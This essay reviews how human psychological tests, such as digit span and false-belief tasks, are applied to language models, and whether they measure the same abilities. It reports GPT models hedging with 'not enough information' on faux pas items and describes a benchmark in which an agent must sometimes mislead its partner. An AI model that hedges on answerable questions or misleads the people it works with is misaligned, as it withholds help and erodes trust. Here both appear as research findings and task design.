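The test may be reliable for both people and the model, but it measures people's memory and the model's ability to copy. On the human scale, a score of 9.8 would mean a memory of nearly 13 digits. Models that copy less accurately would get lower scores, so a leaderboard meant to compare models' memory could rank them by how well they copy instead.

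A language model can score close to 10 because the digits are still in its prompt, and a person who could read them from a card would do the same. A tester could delete the digits from the prompt before asking for them, but a language model on its own retains nothing from one prompt to the next. It could pass only if the harness saved the digits somewhere, and the test would then measure how well that storage worked.

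### The argument against human tests

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones for it. They compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

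One argument for doubting that human tests measure the same thing in language models is based on how psychologists make those tests. They define a construct, write items for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and try the items on a sample of that population. They then check which items vary together, replace the poor ones and test again. The resulting scores have a meaning for that population, but in a language model the items may relate to the construct differently, or the construct may not apply at all.

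Sühr and colleagues use a stricter definition of invariance, under which test-takers with equal ability must have the same whole distribution of scores, not just the same average. They describe the score on item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the ability or trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and $\lambda_i$ is the loading, which expresses how much the answer changes with the trait. In the digit-span example, the loading of the total score on memory is 1 for people and 0 for the model. If only the baselines differ, extra ability raises scores equally in both populations, but equal scores no longer mean equal ability.

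To show how a check works, they use a questionnaire item about being inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variation in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between 470 individuals, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between 100 runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of open-mindedness, differences between its answers could not reflect differences in that level, however well the item measured it. The same would be true if one person took the test 100 times. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they also report no invariance when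 they created variation in other ways, such as by giving the model personas (characters to present). Using many models instead is also a problem, because many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from only a few originals.

The paper argues more convincingly that whoever uses a test to certify a model has to supply the evidence. Language models have passed bar exams, but a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that AI had generated. The designers of an exam for human lawyers have little reason to check whether candidates invent cases, because few would. Anyone who uses the exam to certify a model therefore has to test for weaknesses that the exam's designers could safely ignore.

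Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A gain of ten percentage points in law adds about 176 correct answers, whereas the same gain in chemistry adds about 30. Fine-tuning a model on law could therefore raise its total score considerably without making it more generally intelligent. Sühr and colleagues still think benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of a human trait.

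### The case for human baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for more comparison with people. It takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, so judging how close a system is to AGI requires knowing how people do on the same tasks.

One proposal is to test a system on a broad set of private tasks covering ten cognitive faculties, and to give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system could, for example, beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning.

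Burnell and colleagues agree with Sühr and colleagues that some parts of human cognition may not apply to machines, but they would probably disagree about digit span. Burnell and colleagues define memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, and deliberately ignore the mechanism. By that definition, a model that copies digits from its prompt has kept track of them. But their rule about equal tools would then allow people a card with the digits on it. People and models would both score near the maximum, so we would learn almost nothing from the test.

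They recognise that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, they write, the test measures its ability to search. They still prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose its parts and people will use the whole system.

A percentile is meaningful without measurement invariance if it only describes scores on these tasks. Concluding that the system has a better memory than most people, and will remember a customer's instructions next week, also requires invariance. Human baselines are necessary for comparing machines with people, but they can't justify that conclusion on their own. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

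### Comparing the structure of people's and models' answers

If a test measures the same thing in people and models, items that are hard for people should also be hard for models, and items whose scores correlate in one group should correlate in the other. Several 2026 studies have made these comparisons, often by asking a model to answer in the roles of many different people.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order of item difficulty found in humans, though this varies widely between tests and subjects. Their difficulty estimates can still be far from the true values. In one example, the true values ran only from −2 to 2, but the typical error was 1.90. If the true values covered that range evenly, rating every item as average would have given a typical error of about 1.15. On a Brazilian achievement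 test with 1,031 items, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

*Can Large Language Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* found a similar problem with fourth-grade mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011, an international survey of pupils. GPT-4o and GPT-5 generated answers whose scores were too high and too close together. Better models can be worse at imitating people. GPT-4's accuracy followed the ability level in its instructions less closely than GPT-3.5's did, apparently because models trained to be helpful aim for the right answer.

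*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares people's ratings of their own digital skills with ratings from a language model playing different personas. Its infit statistic compares the unexplained variation in the answers with what the human results predict. A value of 1 is normal, and a lower value means that the answers are too predictable. Infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 for people, but was between 0.45 and 0.68 for the language model on 12 of the 14 items. The model also treated the other two items, about malware, as much harder than people did. The difference was 1.8 units, which on a yes-or-no item would reduce a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 14 per cent.

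*Factor structure.* *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines questionnaires about work. A common way to compare the loadings of $n$ items in people, $a_1$ to $a_n$, with their loadings in models, $b_1$ to $b_n$, is the congruence coefficient

$$\varphi = \frac{a_1 b_1 + \dots + a_n b_n}{\sqrt{(a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2)(b_1^2 + \dots + b_n^2)}}$$

which equals 1 when the two patterns are proportional. For one questionnaire the average was 0.859, which looks like fairly good agreement, but chance alone would have given 0.764. High values are easy to get because loadings on the same factor are usually all positive. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in people and 0.5 for every item in a model give a congruence of 0.99, even though the model's factor doesn't distinguish between the items. The models also tended to merge separate scales. A persona described as hardworking would get high ratings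 both for its core tasks and for helping beyond them.

These studies are good evidence against using models in place of people to try out a test. They are weaker evidence about whether a test measures an ability in the model itself, because a model that can't convincingly imitate a weak pupil may still be good at mathematics.

Studies that give the tests to models address this question more directly. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) found that two personality questionnaires did not validly measure similar constructs in people and in three models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests cognitive abilities, reports that grouping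 tasks by the human ability they are supposed to share predicted the scores of 54 models no more reliably than grouping them at random.

### A neuropsychological battery

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) adapted three established human tests for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Intended ability | Main change for models |
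|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | Completes a 3 × 3 grid of patterns | Abstract reasoning | A new version in text |
| Spatial Working Memory | Finds tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly | Working memory | All earlier moves stay in view |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Matches cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning | Cognitive flexibility | All earlier moves stay in view |

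The box test has the same problem as digit span. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that keeping earlier moves in view removes the need to hold information in memory, but they say the model still has to use and update that information. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of valid guesses that were not avoidable errors. A player who finds six of eight tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 valid guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

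Eleven people also took the box test, averaging 0.900 without a record of their moves and 0.981 with one. Most of the difficulty for them was therefore in remembering their moves, and with the record the test could hardly distinguish one person from another. Researchers have used the original test to identify people at risk of psychosis, but that evidence of validity doesn't automatically apply to a version that removes the need to remember.

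Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even with all their moves in view. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information about the state of the game. This suggests that GPT-5 could manipulate the information but had trouble reading it from the picture. Haznitrama and colleagues count some basic reading errors separately, such as choosing a box that doesn't exist, but a model that misreads a picture could also reopen an empty box, which they would score as a failure to keep track.

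The text and picture versions of the matrices may not measure the same ability. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that they do because abstract reasoning, by definition, doesn't depend on format, but a definition can't guarantee what particular items measure. People in an earlier study got 81 per cent of the picture items right, while the nine people who tried each text format got 43 or 44 per cent. The models generally did better with text. Since the two versions contain different problems, these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the format.

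Across the three tests, roughly the same conditions were hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people. Their rank correlations with people were 0.72 and 0.79, and the median correlation between two people was 0.787. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. A score is unlikely to mean the same thing for a model and a person if the conditions that are hard for people are easy for the model.

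The average score on the battery also correlated 0.86 with scores on 11 standard benchmarks, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97. In a separate analysis of 156 models, a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across ten benchmarks. That factor could be a general ability, but Sühr and colleagues point out that such correlations might also reflect model size and the amount of training data.

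### Subjects who cannot be asked

Researchers who study infants and animals can't explain a task to their subjects or ask how they solved it, so they have to rely on behaviour. Voudouris, who applies these methods to AI systems, gives the example of a cat that George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with its hind legs. If it understood the latch, it could probably open slightly different doors. If it was imitating people, it must have watched them first. If it had learned by trial and error, it would probably fail with a new design, and if it had learned to respond to the door's colour, it might fail if the door were repainted.

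Infants may fail Jean Piaget's test of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them, for several reasons. The experimenter covers a toy with a cloth while an infant watches. Infants younger than about nine months don't search for it, and Piaget concluded that they don't understand that it still exists. But searching also requires an infant to remember the toy and coordinate several movements, so an infant who knows that the toy is there may still fail.

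Looking-time studies don't require infants to search for a hidden object. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it, and in the other it kept going as if the box were no longer there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to stop the screen. They might simply have liked the full swing, so the experimenters also tried placing the box beside the screen, out of its way. The results supported the first interpretation.

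A language model has no gaze to measure, but it predicts what comes next, so the nearest equivalent is the probability it gives to each event. If it has learned that objects still exist when hidden, it should give the impossible event a lower probability than the possible one. The control matters just as much here, because the model could also give the impossible event a low probability if its training data rarely showed a full swing.

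The 2012 study in the dispute over whether infants prefer helpers compared three conditions that differed in when the climber bounced. The hinderer is the puppet that pushed the climber down.

| When the climber bounced | Choice if infants prefer helpers | Choice if infants like bouncing | Infants' actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, with the helper | Helper | Helper | Favoured the helper |
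| At the bottom, with the hinderer | Helper | Hinderer | Favoured the hinderer |
| In both scenes | Helper | Neither | About half each |

The first row repeats the original experiment, in which both explanations predict the same choice. The later replication in 37 laboratories had a negative result, which is strong evidence against a robust preference for helpers but doesn't show that infants like bouncing. If the replication kept the bounce at the top, infants who liked bouncing should still have chosen the helper.

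### Mitchell's six principles

Melanie Mitchell uses cases like these in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* to support six principles for testing AI systems.

| Principle | Case | What the case illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities | Photographs of a smiling baby, monkey and robot | The same expression can mean happiness, terror or the output of a program |
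| Doubt your own and others' explanations, and use controls | Clever Hans and the helper puppets | A cue or a bounce can produce the expected behaviour |
| Vary the test items | Letter analogies in altered alphabets | A high score can depend on familiar material |
| Ask how the system gets its answers | ConceptARC's stated rules | A correct grid can come with an unintended rule |
| Separate performance from competence | Piaget's hidden toy, and ConceptARC in pictures | Other demands of a task can hide an ability |
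| Study errors and value negative results | GPT-4's mistakes on unlikely text | Errors can reveal how a system works |

Most of these principles would improve any test. The one about human qualities matters especially for language models because, unlike infants and horses, they write fluently. As a result, a tester may give a chatbot a law exam without questioning whether an exam made for people is suitable for it.

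Mitchell also complains that AI conferences look down on repeating and refining other people's experiments, and that researchers who offer unexciting explanations get called sceptics or deniers. She is right that repetition matters, but she doesn't discuss a practical obstacle, which is that language models change within months. Infants were much the same throughout the argument about helper puppets, which ran from 2007 to 2024, but an equally long dispute about language models would outlast many generations of them. Researchers could preserve the tests and controls and run them again on each new model, provided they keep the items out of the training data.

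### Animal tests for artificial agents

Voudouris describes Animal-AI as a virtual laboratory where researchers can give artificial agents tests based on work with animals and with children too young to speak. The tests cover keeping track of hidden objects, using tools and counting. They don't involve language, so researchers can use them on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, such as those that play computer games.

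An object-permanence test in such an environment could let an agent watch a reward roll behind one of two walls, then make it walk around an obstacle that hides both walls before it chooses one. An agent that only moves towards rewards it can see would have nothing to follow during the detour. The tester would also need to run the same layout with transparent walls, because an agent that failed there would have trouble with the route, not with hidden objects. A pass would still be ambiguous if the agent had practised on thousands of similar layouts. It might have learned to turn left whenever something moved left, so the tester should sometimes arrange the detour so that reaching the correct wall requires a right turn.

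Researchers can also test animals for transitive inference without giving them instructions. Transitive inference is the ability to work out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. Mitchell recommends a paper by Rane and colleagues that uses it as a case study in applying principles of animal cognition to language models. In the usual version for animals, the subject learns four pairs by reward: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The tester then offers B and D, which have never appeared together. A and E would be a poor test, because A has always earned a reward and E never has. B and D each win in one pair and lose in another, so counting wins gives a tie.

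A subject could still choose B without working out the order. It quickly learns to pick A over B, so it rarely goes unrewarded for choosing B. C is less attractive than A because it is rewarded in only one of its pairs, so the subject mistakenly picks D over C more often than it picks B over A. After enough trials, B has a better record of rewards than D. A tester can tell the two explanations apart by adding many extra trials with D and E, so that D collects more rewards. A subject that relies on past rewards should then choose D more often, while one that has worked out the order should keep choosing B.

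With a language model, the tester can state the pairs in words, but the controls have to change. The statements all stay in the prompt, so the task doesn't test whether the model can remember them. If the statements are about whales, horses and cats, the model may already know which are heavier, so the names should be invented. If the statements always run from the top of the order to the bottom, choosing whichever name appears first will give the right answer, so the tester should shuffle them and sometimes ask which of the two comes lower in the order.

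## Do false-belief tests show that language models reason about other minds?

The false-belief task is another test from child psychology that researchers have given to language models. Psychologists use it to measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use this to explain or predict their behaviour. The term dates from 1978 and is slightly misleading, because someone can have the ability without having anything like a theory.

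Reasoning about other minds includes at least tracking beliefs, inferring intentions, and using those inferences to decide what to do. The debate about language models began in 2023 with tracking beliefs, but much of the recent research is about whether models use what they infer.

### A false-belief story and its controls

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and the tester asks where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" has relied on their own knowledge instead of Sally's belief. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to reveal this error, because if it were true, the child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is.

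Another version uses a container with a misleading label. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used 20 newly written tasks of each kind. In one of the misleading-label tasks, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn and labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't look inside.

The model then has to complete two sentences, each in a fresh session. The first checks whether it has followed the story: Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of ___. If the model doesn't answer "popcorn", we can learn little from its other answer. The second tests whether it tracks Sam's belief. Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ___, and the right answer is "chocolate".

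A model could also reach "chocolate" by a shortcut, so the task includes control conditions in which Sam's belief is true.

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | Answering with the real contents |
| Contents and label swapped | Popcorn | Preferring one word whatever the story says |
| Sam looks inside first | Popcorn | Repeating the label |
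| The label is correct | Popcorn | Assuming that someone who can't see inside must be wrong |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn | Repeating the label because Sam has read it |

Each true-belief story also has a swapped version, which makes eight stories and 16 answers. A model solves the task only if it gets all 16 right. Guessing between the two words would succeed once in 65,536 attempts. But even a model that got each answer right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would solve only 44 per cent of the tasks.

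Kosinski also presented the story to GPT-4 one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which only says that the bag is full of popcorn, the model nearly always had Sam tell her friend about popcorn. By the end of the story, it always had her say chocolate. So its answer depended on the information about Sam's situation in the later sentences, or at least on their wording.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

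Kosinski's first results were more dramatic than his final ones. In his March 2023 paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, he reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of the tasks, doing as well as children of three and a half, and that a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, doing as well as six-year-olds. He suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

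After criticism, Kosinski revised the tasks and added the true-belief controls. GPT-3.5 now solved 20 per cent of them, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, and the older models solved none. Much of the early success must have come from shortcuts that the controls ruled out, or from more lenient scoring. Kosinski again compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds, but the data on children came from earlier studies that did not use his 16-answer tasks, so the ages are only a rough guide.

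Kosinski posed a dilemma. If the tests are valid, then models that pass them have theory of mind, and if the models don't have it, psychologists need to reconsider what they have been measuring in children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) challenged both the results and the dilemma. Ullman made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best-performing model at the time. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box and leaves too.

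| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in its old place | 94% |
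| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is in its old place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in its old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in its old place | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gives the right answer to 100 simple products but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should call it 99 per cent successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the products. He also rejected the dilemma, and his objection is another example of the measurement invariance problem. A test can be valid for people and still provide little evidence about a machine that passes it, because people have good reason to think that other people solve it by reasoning about beliefs.

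Small changes to the prompt could change GPT-3.5's answers, which complicates the critic's case too. When Ullman asked what Sam, delighted with her transparent bag, loves eating, the model correctly favoured popcorn. He had first reported that it favoured chocolate, but traced the mistake to an extra space in his prompt.

### Were the alterations trivial?

Ullman assumed that people would find his changes easy. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave alterations of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. GPT models also did poorly, and significantly worse than the people, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Ullman co-wrote that paper, so he now accepts that people's performance needs to be measured.

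The altered stories also require knowledge that has nothing to do with minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This is a fairly small auxiliary demand, and knowing what people can see is arguably part of knowing what they believe.

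The error about Mark is harder to excuse, because Mark put the cat in the box himself and the question doesn't depend on understanding glass or labels. A system that has learned from many similar stories to say that characters look in the old place will answer correctly about John and incorrectly about Mark, as GPT-3.5 did. The wording may have contributed, since the story says that neither man knows what happened while he was away.

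### A pass without the ability and a failure with it

Strachan and colleagues gave five kinds of theory-of-mind test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, and compared the results with people's. Each model was tested in 15 separate sessions. They wrote new items because the models might have seen published ones in training. All three models did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories.

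Their true-belief control catches a model that always names the last place mentioned, but not one that always names the old place. In the control, the second character moves a different object, so the first character should look in the old place, just as in the false-belief story. Kosinski's controls and the question about Mark are better at catching a model that always names the old place.

The most informative results came from the test of faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. LLaMA2 did better than people on this test, GPT-4 did worse, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

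The GPT models knew that Jill would be hurt. Nearly all their errors consisted of saying that the story didn't give enough information, and only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker had known. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models could not infer what the speaker knew.
- They could think of the right explanation but could not rank it above the others.
- They could tell which explanation was likeliest but would not commit to it.

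To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the explanation that it had been reluctant to commit. The researchers suspect that training to avoid made-up facts caused this caution, though they didn't test that. "Unclear" was also a defensible answer, since the story never states what Lisa knew.

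Always answering that the speaker didn't know would have earned a perfect score on both forms of the test, so the researchers wrote new stories in three versions. In one, the remark implied that the speaker didn't know; in another, that the speaker did; and in the third, neither. GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction with each version, and 42 of its 90 responses to the neutral version expressed uncertainty. LLaMA2 gave much the same answers whether the story implied knowledge or left it open, and it identified an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. LLaMA2 therefore probably outscored humans on the original test because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied.

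GPT-4 also did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' intentions in a set of "strange stories". These results are weaker evidence that the model infers intentions, because only the faux pas test received such thorough follow-up.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the claim that a model "has" theory of mind. It can mean that the model's answers match people's, or that the model computes them in the way people do. The strongest meaning is that both infer beliefs from actions using something like a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Favourable studies mostly show matching answers, while unfavourable ones mostly alter the stories to show that the computation is different, so both can be right.

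Psychologists often express the "running backwards" idea with Bayes' rule. If $M$ is a mental state and $A$ an action, then

$$P(M \mid A) \propto P(A \mid M)\,P(M)$$

Suppose John is equally likely to think that the cat is in the basket or in the box, and that 90 per cent of the time people go to the place where they think the cat is. If John walks to the basket, the probability that he thinks the cat is there rises from 50 to 90 per cent. A system that computes this can handle new containers and characters even if its training data included no similar story.

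Hu and colleagues favour the computational standard. They use the example of the mirror test, in which an animal with a dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. A robot that moves its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors pick up a red dot would pass this test without recognising anything, but the test could still be a good one for children.

This standard is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. Some think people simulate what they would do, and others think people judge directly from visible features. Until this is settled, nobody can check whether a model does the same thing. The standard could also lead researchers to dismiss a model that reliably works out beliefs by a different method. The tests that Hu and colleagues recommend avoid much of this problem. They vary what a character has seen, wants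 and believes, and check whether a system's success carries over to new situations.

Hu and colleagues also warn about "training away". If a company updates its model on published failures, the next version may account for transparent bags without reasoning any better about other characters. Later success on Ullman's stories is then hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that nobody can change unnoticed. Even with a new story, a model might answer correctly from general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, the model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there.

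Mentioning a detail in a written false-belief test can also suggest that it matters. Someone watching a puppet show would hardly notice that Sam can't smell the popcorn, but a reader who is told so may infer that Sam must rely on the label.

### Predicting someone and adapting to them

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) object that most tests don't require a model to use its predictions. They call predicting another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and adapting to that behaviour functional theory of mind. They argue that a language model that can predict an opponent's behaviour won't necessarily use the prediction, whereas testers assume that a person would.

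Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measure adaptation by regret, the difference between the best possible reward $r_t^{*}$ and the reward $r_t$ that the model actually earned, averaged over $T$ rounds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper gives a regret of 0, and choosing at random gives about 1.

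| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock, paper, scissors, LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but chose its own almost at random. Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against an opponent who has played rock 50 times in a row.

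In the last row of the table, a program that counts past moves predicts the opponent better than any of the language models, so the prediction doesn't require any idea of what the opponent believes. The experiment therefore shows that these models failed to use a prediction, which matters, but not that they failed to use a belief. Another limitation is that the models are now old.

Riemer and colleagues differ from Hu and colleagues about what to look for. Riemer and colleagues require only that a system adapt well, whether or not it represents mental states. A system that adapted perfectly by an unfamiliar method would satisfy them but leave Hu and colleagues' main question open.

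### From stories to action

Predicting what someone will do next is the smallest step from tracking a belief to using it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with two-sentence stories. Language models generated 3,600 of them, and the dataset keeps the 1,147 that three human annotators all approved. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The model being tested has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

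The latest version of the study covers 21 models. The stronger ones, including GPT-5, got more than 95 per cent of the questions about awareness right. Even large models such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at least 30 per cent worse on predicting behaviour, where only o1-preview scored above 80 per cent, with 84.1. Judging the behaviour was harder still, and leading models scored below 25 per cent, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026).

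These questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score of 25 per cent means that a model usually judged Mary as though she knew about the mould, after saying in a separate answer that she didn't. Half of each story is about the mould, which may contribute to this, but people were more consistent across the three questions.

Interactive tests put the model into the situation itself. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) places two or more agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send a limited number of messages. To succeed, an agent may have to realise that a partner in another room doesn't know which cabinet to use, and tell the partner in time. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent what another one knows.

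On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed a task in all three attempts, although they got 45 per cent of the belief questions right on average. This looks like a dramatic gap between knowing and doing, but it combines a strict measure of action with a lenient measure of belief. The averages over single attempts are easier to compare. For the four models with complete results, they are:

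| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief answers correct, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief answers correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average | 27.9% | 26.7% | 4.8% | 50.6% |

On the standard tasks there is no gap on average, and the two Gemini models acted better than they answered. The gap appears on the hard tasks. Juneja and colleagues produced these with a generator that they had given more examples of tasks that models failed. This lowers the completion rate by design but doesn't make the belief questions harder. The hard tasks show that a model can often report what a partner knows and still fail to coordinate with that partner, but they don't show how common this is.

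To rule out tasks that were too hard for other reasons, Juneja and colleagues first gave every agent all the private information and kept only the tasks that agents could then complete. They classed 37 of the 40 failures they examined as breakdowns in handling who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the partners who needed to know. In another, the only agent with the right information sent its first message to a partner it could not reach. This second failure could just be bad planning. *ToMAS* (2026), a smaller benchmark built from failures of agent teams, also separates failures in handling who knew what from those with other causes, such as communication rules or tool use.

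Models also fail to use knowledge that has nothing to do with other minds. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, in a simple grid with walls. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they would have by responding as well as possible to their own estimates, even when they had put those estimates into words. The failures in Juneja and colleagues' house may therefore partly reflect a general weakness in acting on knowledge.

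### What the evidence supports so far

Leading models since GPT-4 can usually work out what a character in a short story knows, including in new stories and with true-belief controls. The evidence is much weaker for long interactions, where the four models above got between 17.5 and 63.3 per cent of the belief questions right. A claim that the ability is robust needs results from frozen models on new stories whose answers aren't predictable from everyday habits, along with human scores on the same items. Sceptics need to name a shortcut that predicts both the successes and the failures. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest testing associative learning, as researchers do with animals.

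GPT-4's results on hints and irony are encouraging signs that it can infer intentions, but they come from 2023 and from written stories. LLaMA2's faux pas score shows that passing such a test can easily mislead. The next step would be to pair each hint with a story in which the same words are only a comment. For example, "It's a bit hot in here" is a request to open the window if the speaker is sitting beside someone who can reach it, but probably not if the speaker is alone and talking on the phone.

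Models that pass false-belief tests in stories have not reliably made the same inferences when they act, even models from 2026. To show that this problem is specific to other minds, critics need pairs of equally hard tasks, one that depends on what a partner believes and one that depends on an ordinary fact, such as whether a door is locked. If models do equally badly on both, the problem is how they act on knowledge in general. Defenders need to show that changing only the partner's belief changes the model's actions in the right direction.

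*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a task well suited to testing whether a model reasons about other minds. One agent knows where a treasure is and the other has to find it. They take turns for ten rounds, exchanging messages in every third round. The informed agent has to help its partner in some trials and mislead it in others. Always pointing to the treasure would work only when helping, so success in both conditions requires the agent to influence what its partner believes. A tester could make the task stricter by sometimes letting the partner see the treasure first. A model that tracks beliefs should then stop giving directions.

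## Which abilities need separate tests?

Gu and colleagues found that a language model can correctly say that Mary doesn't know about the mould in her can of Pringles, and then predict that she will report it. Both answers concern the same two-sentence story, but one doesn't reliably predict the other. Two abilities need separate tests when we can't predict the score on one from the score on the other accurately enough for the purpose at hand.

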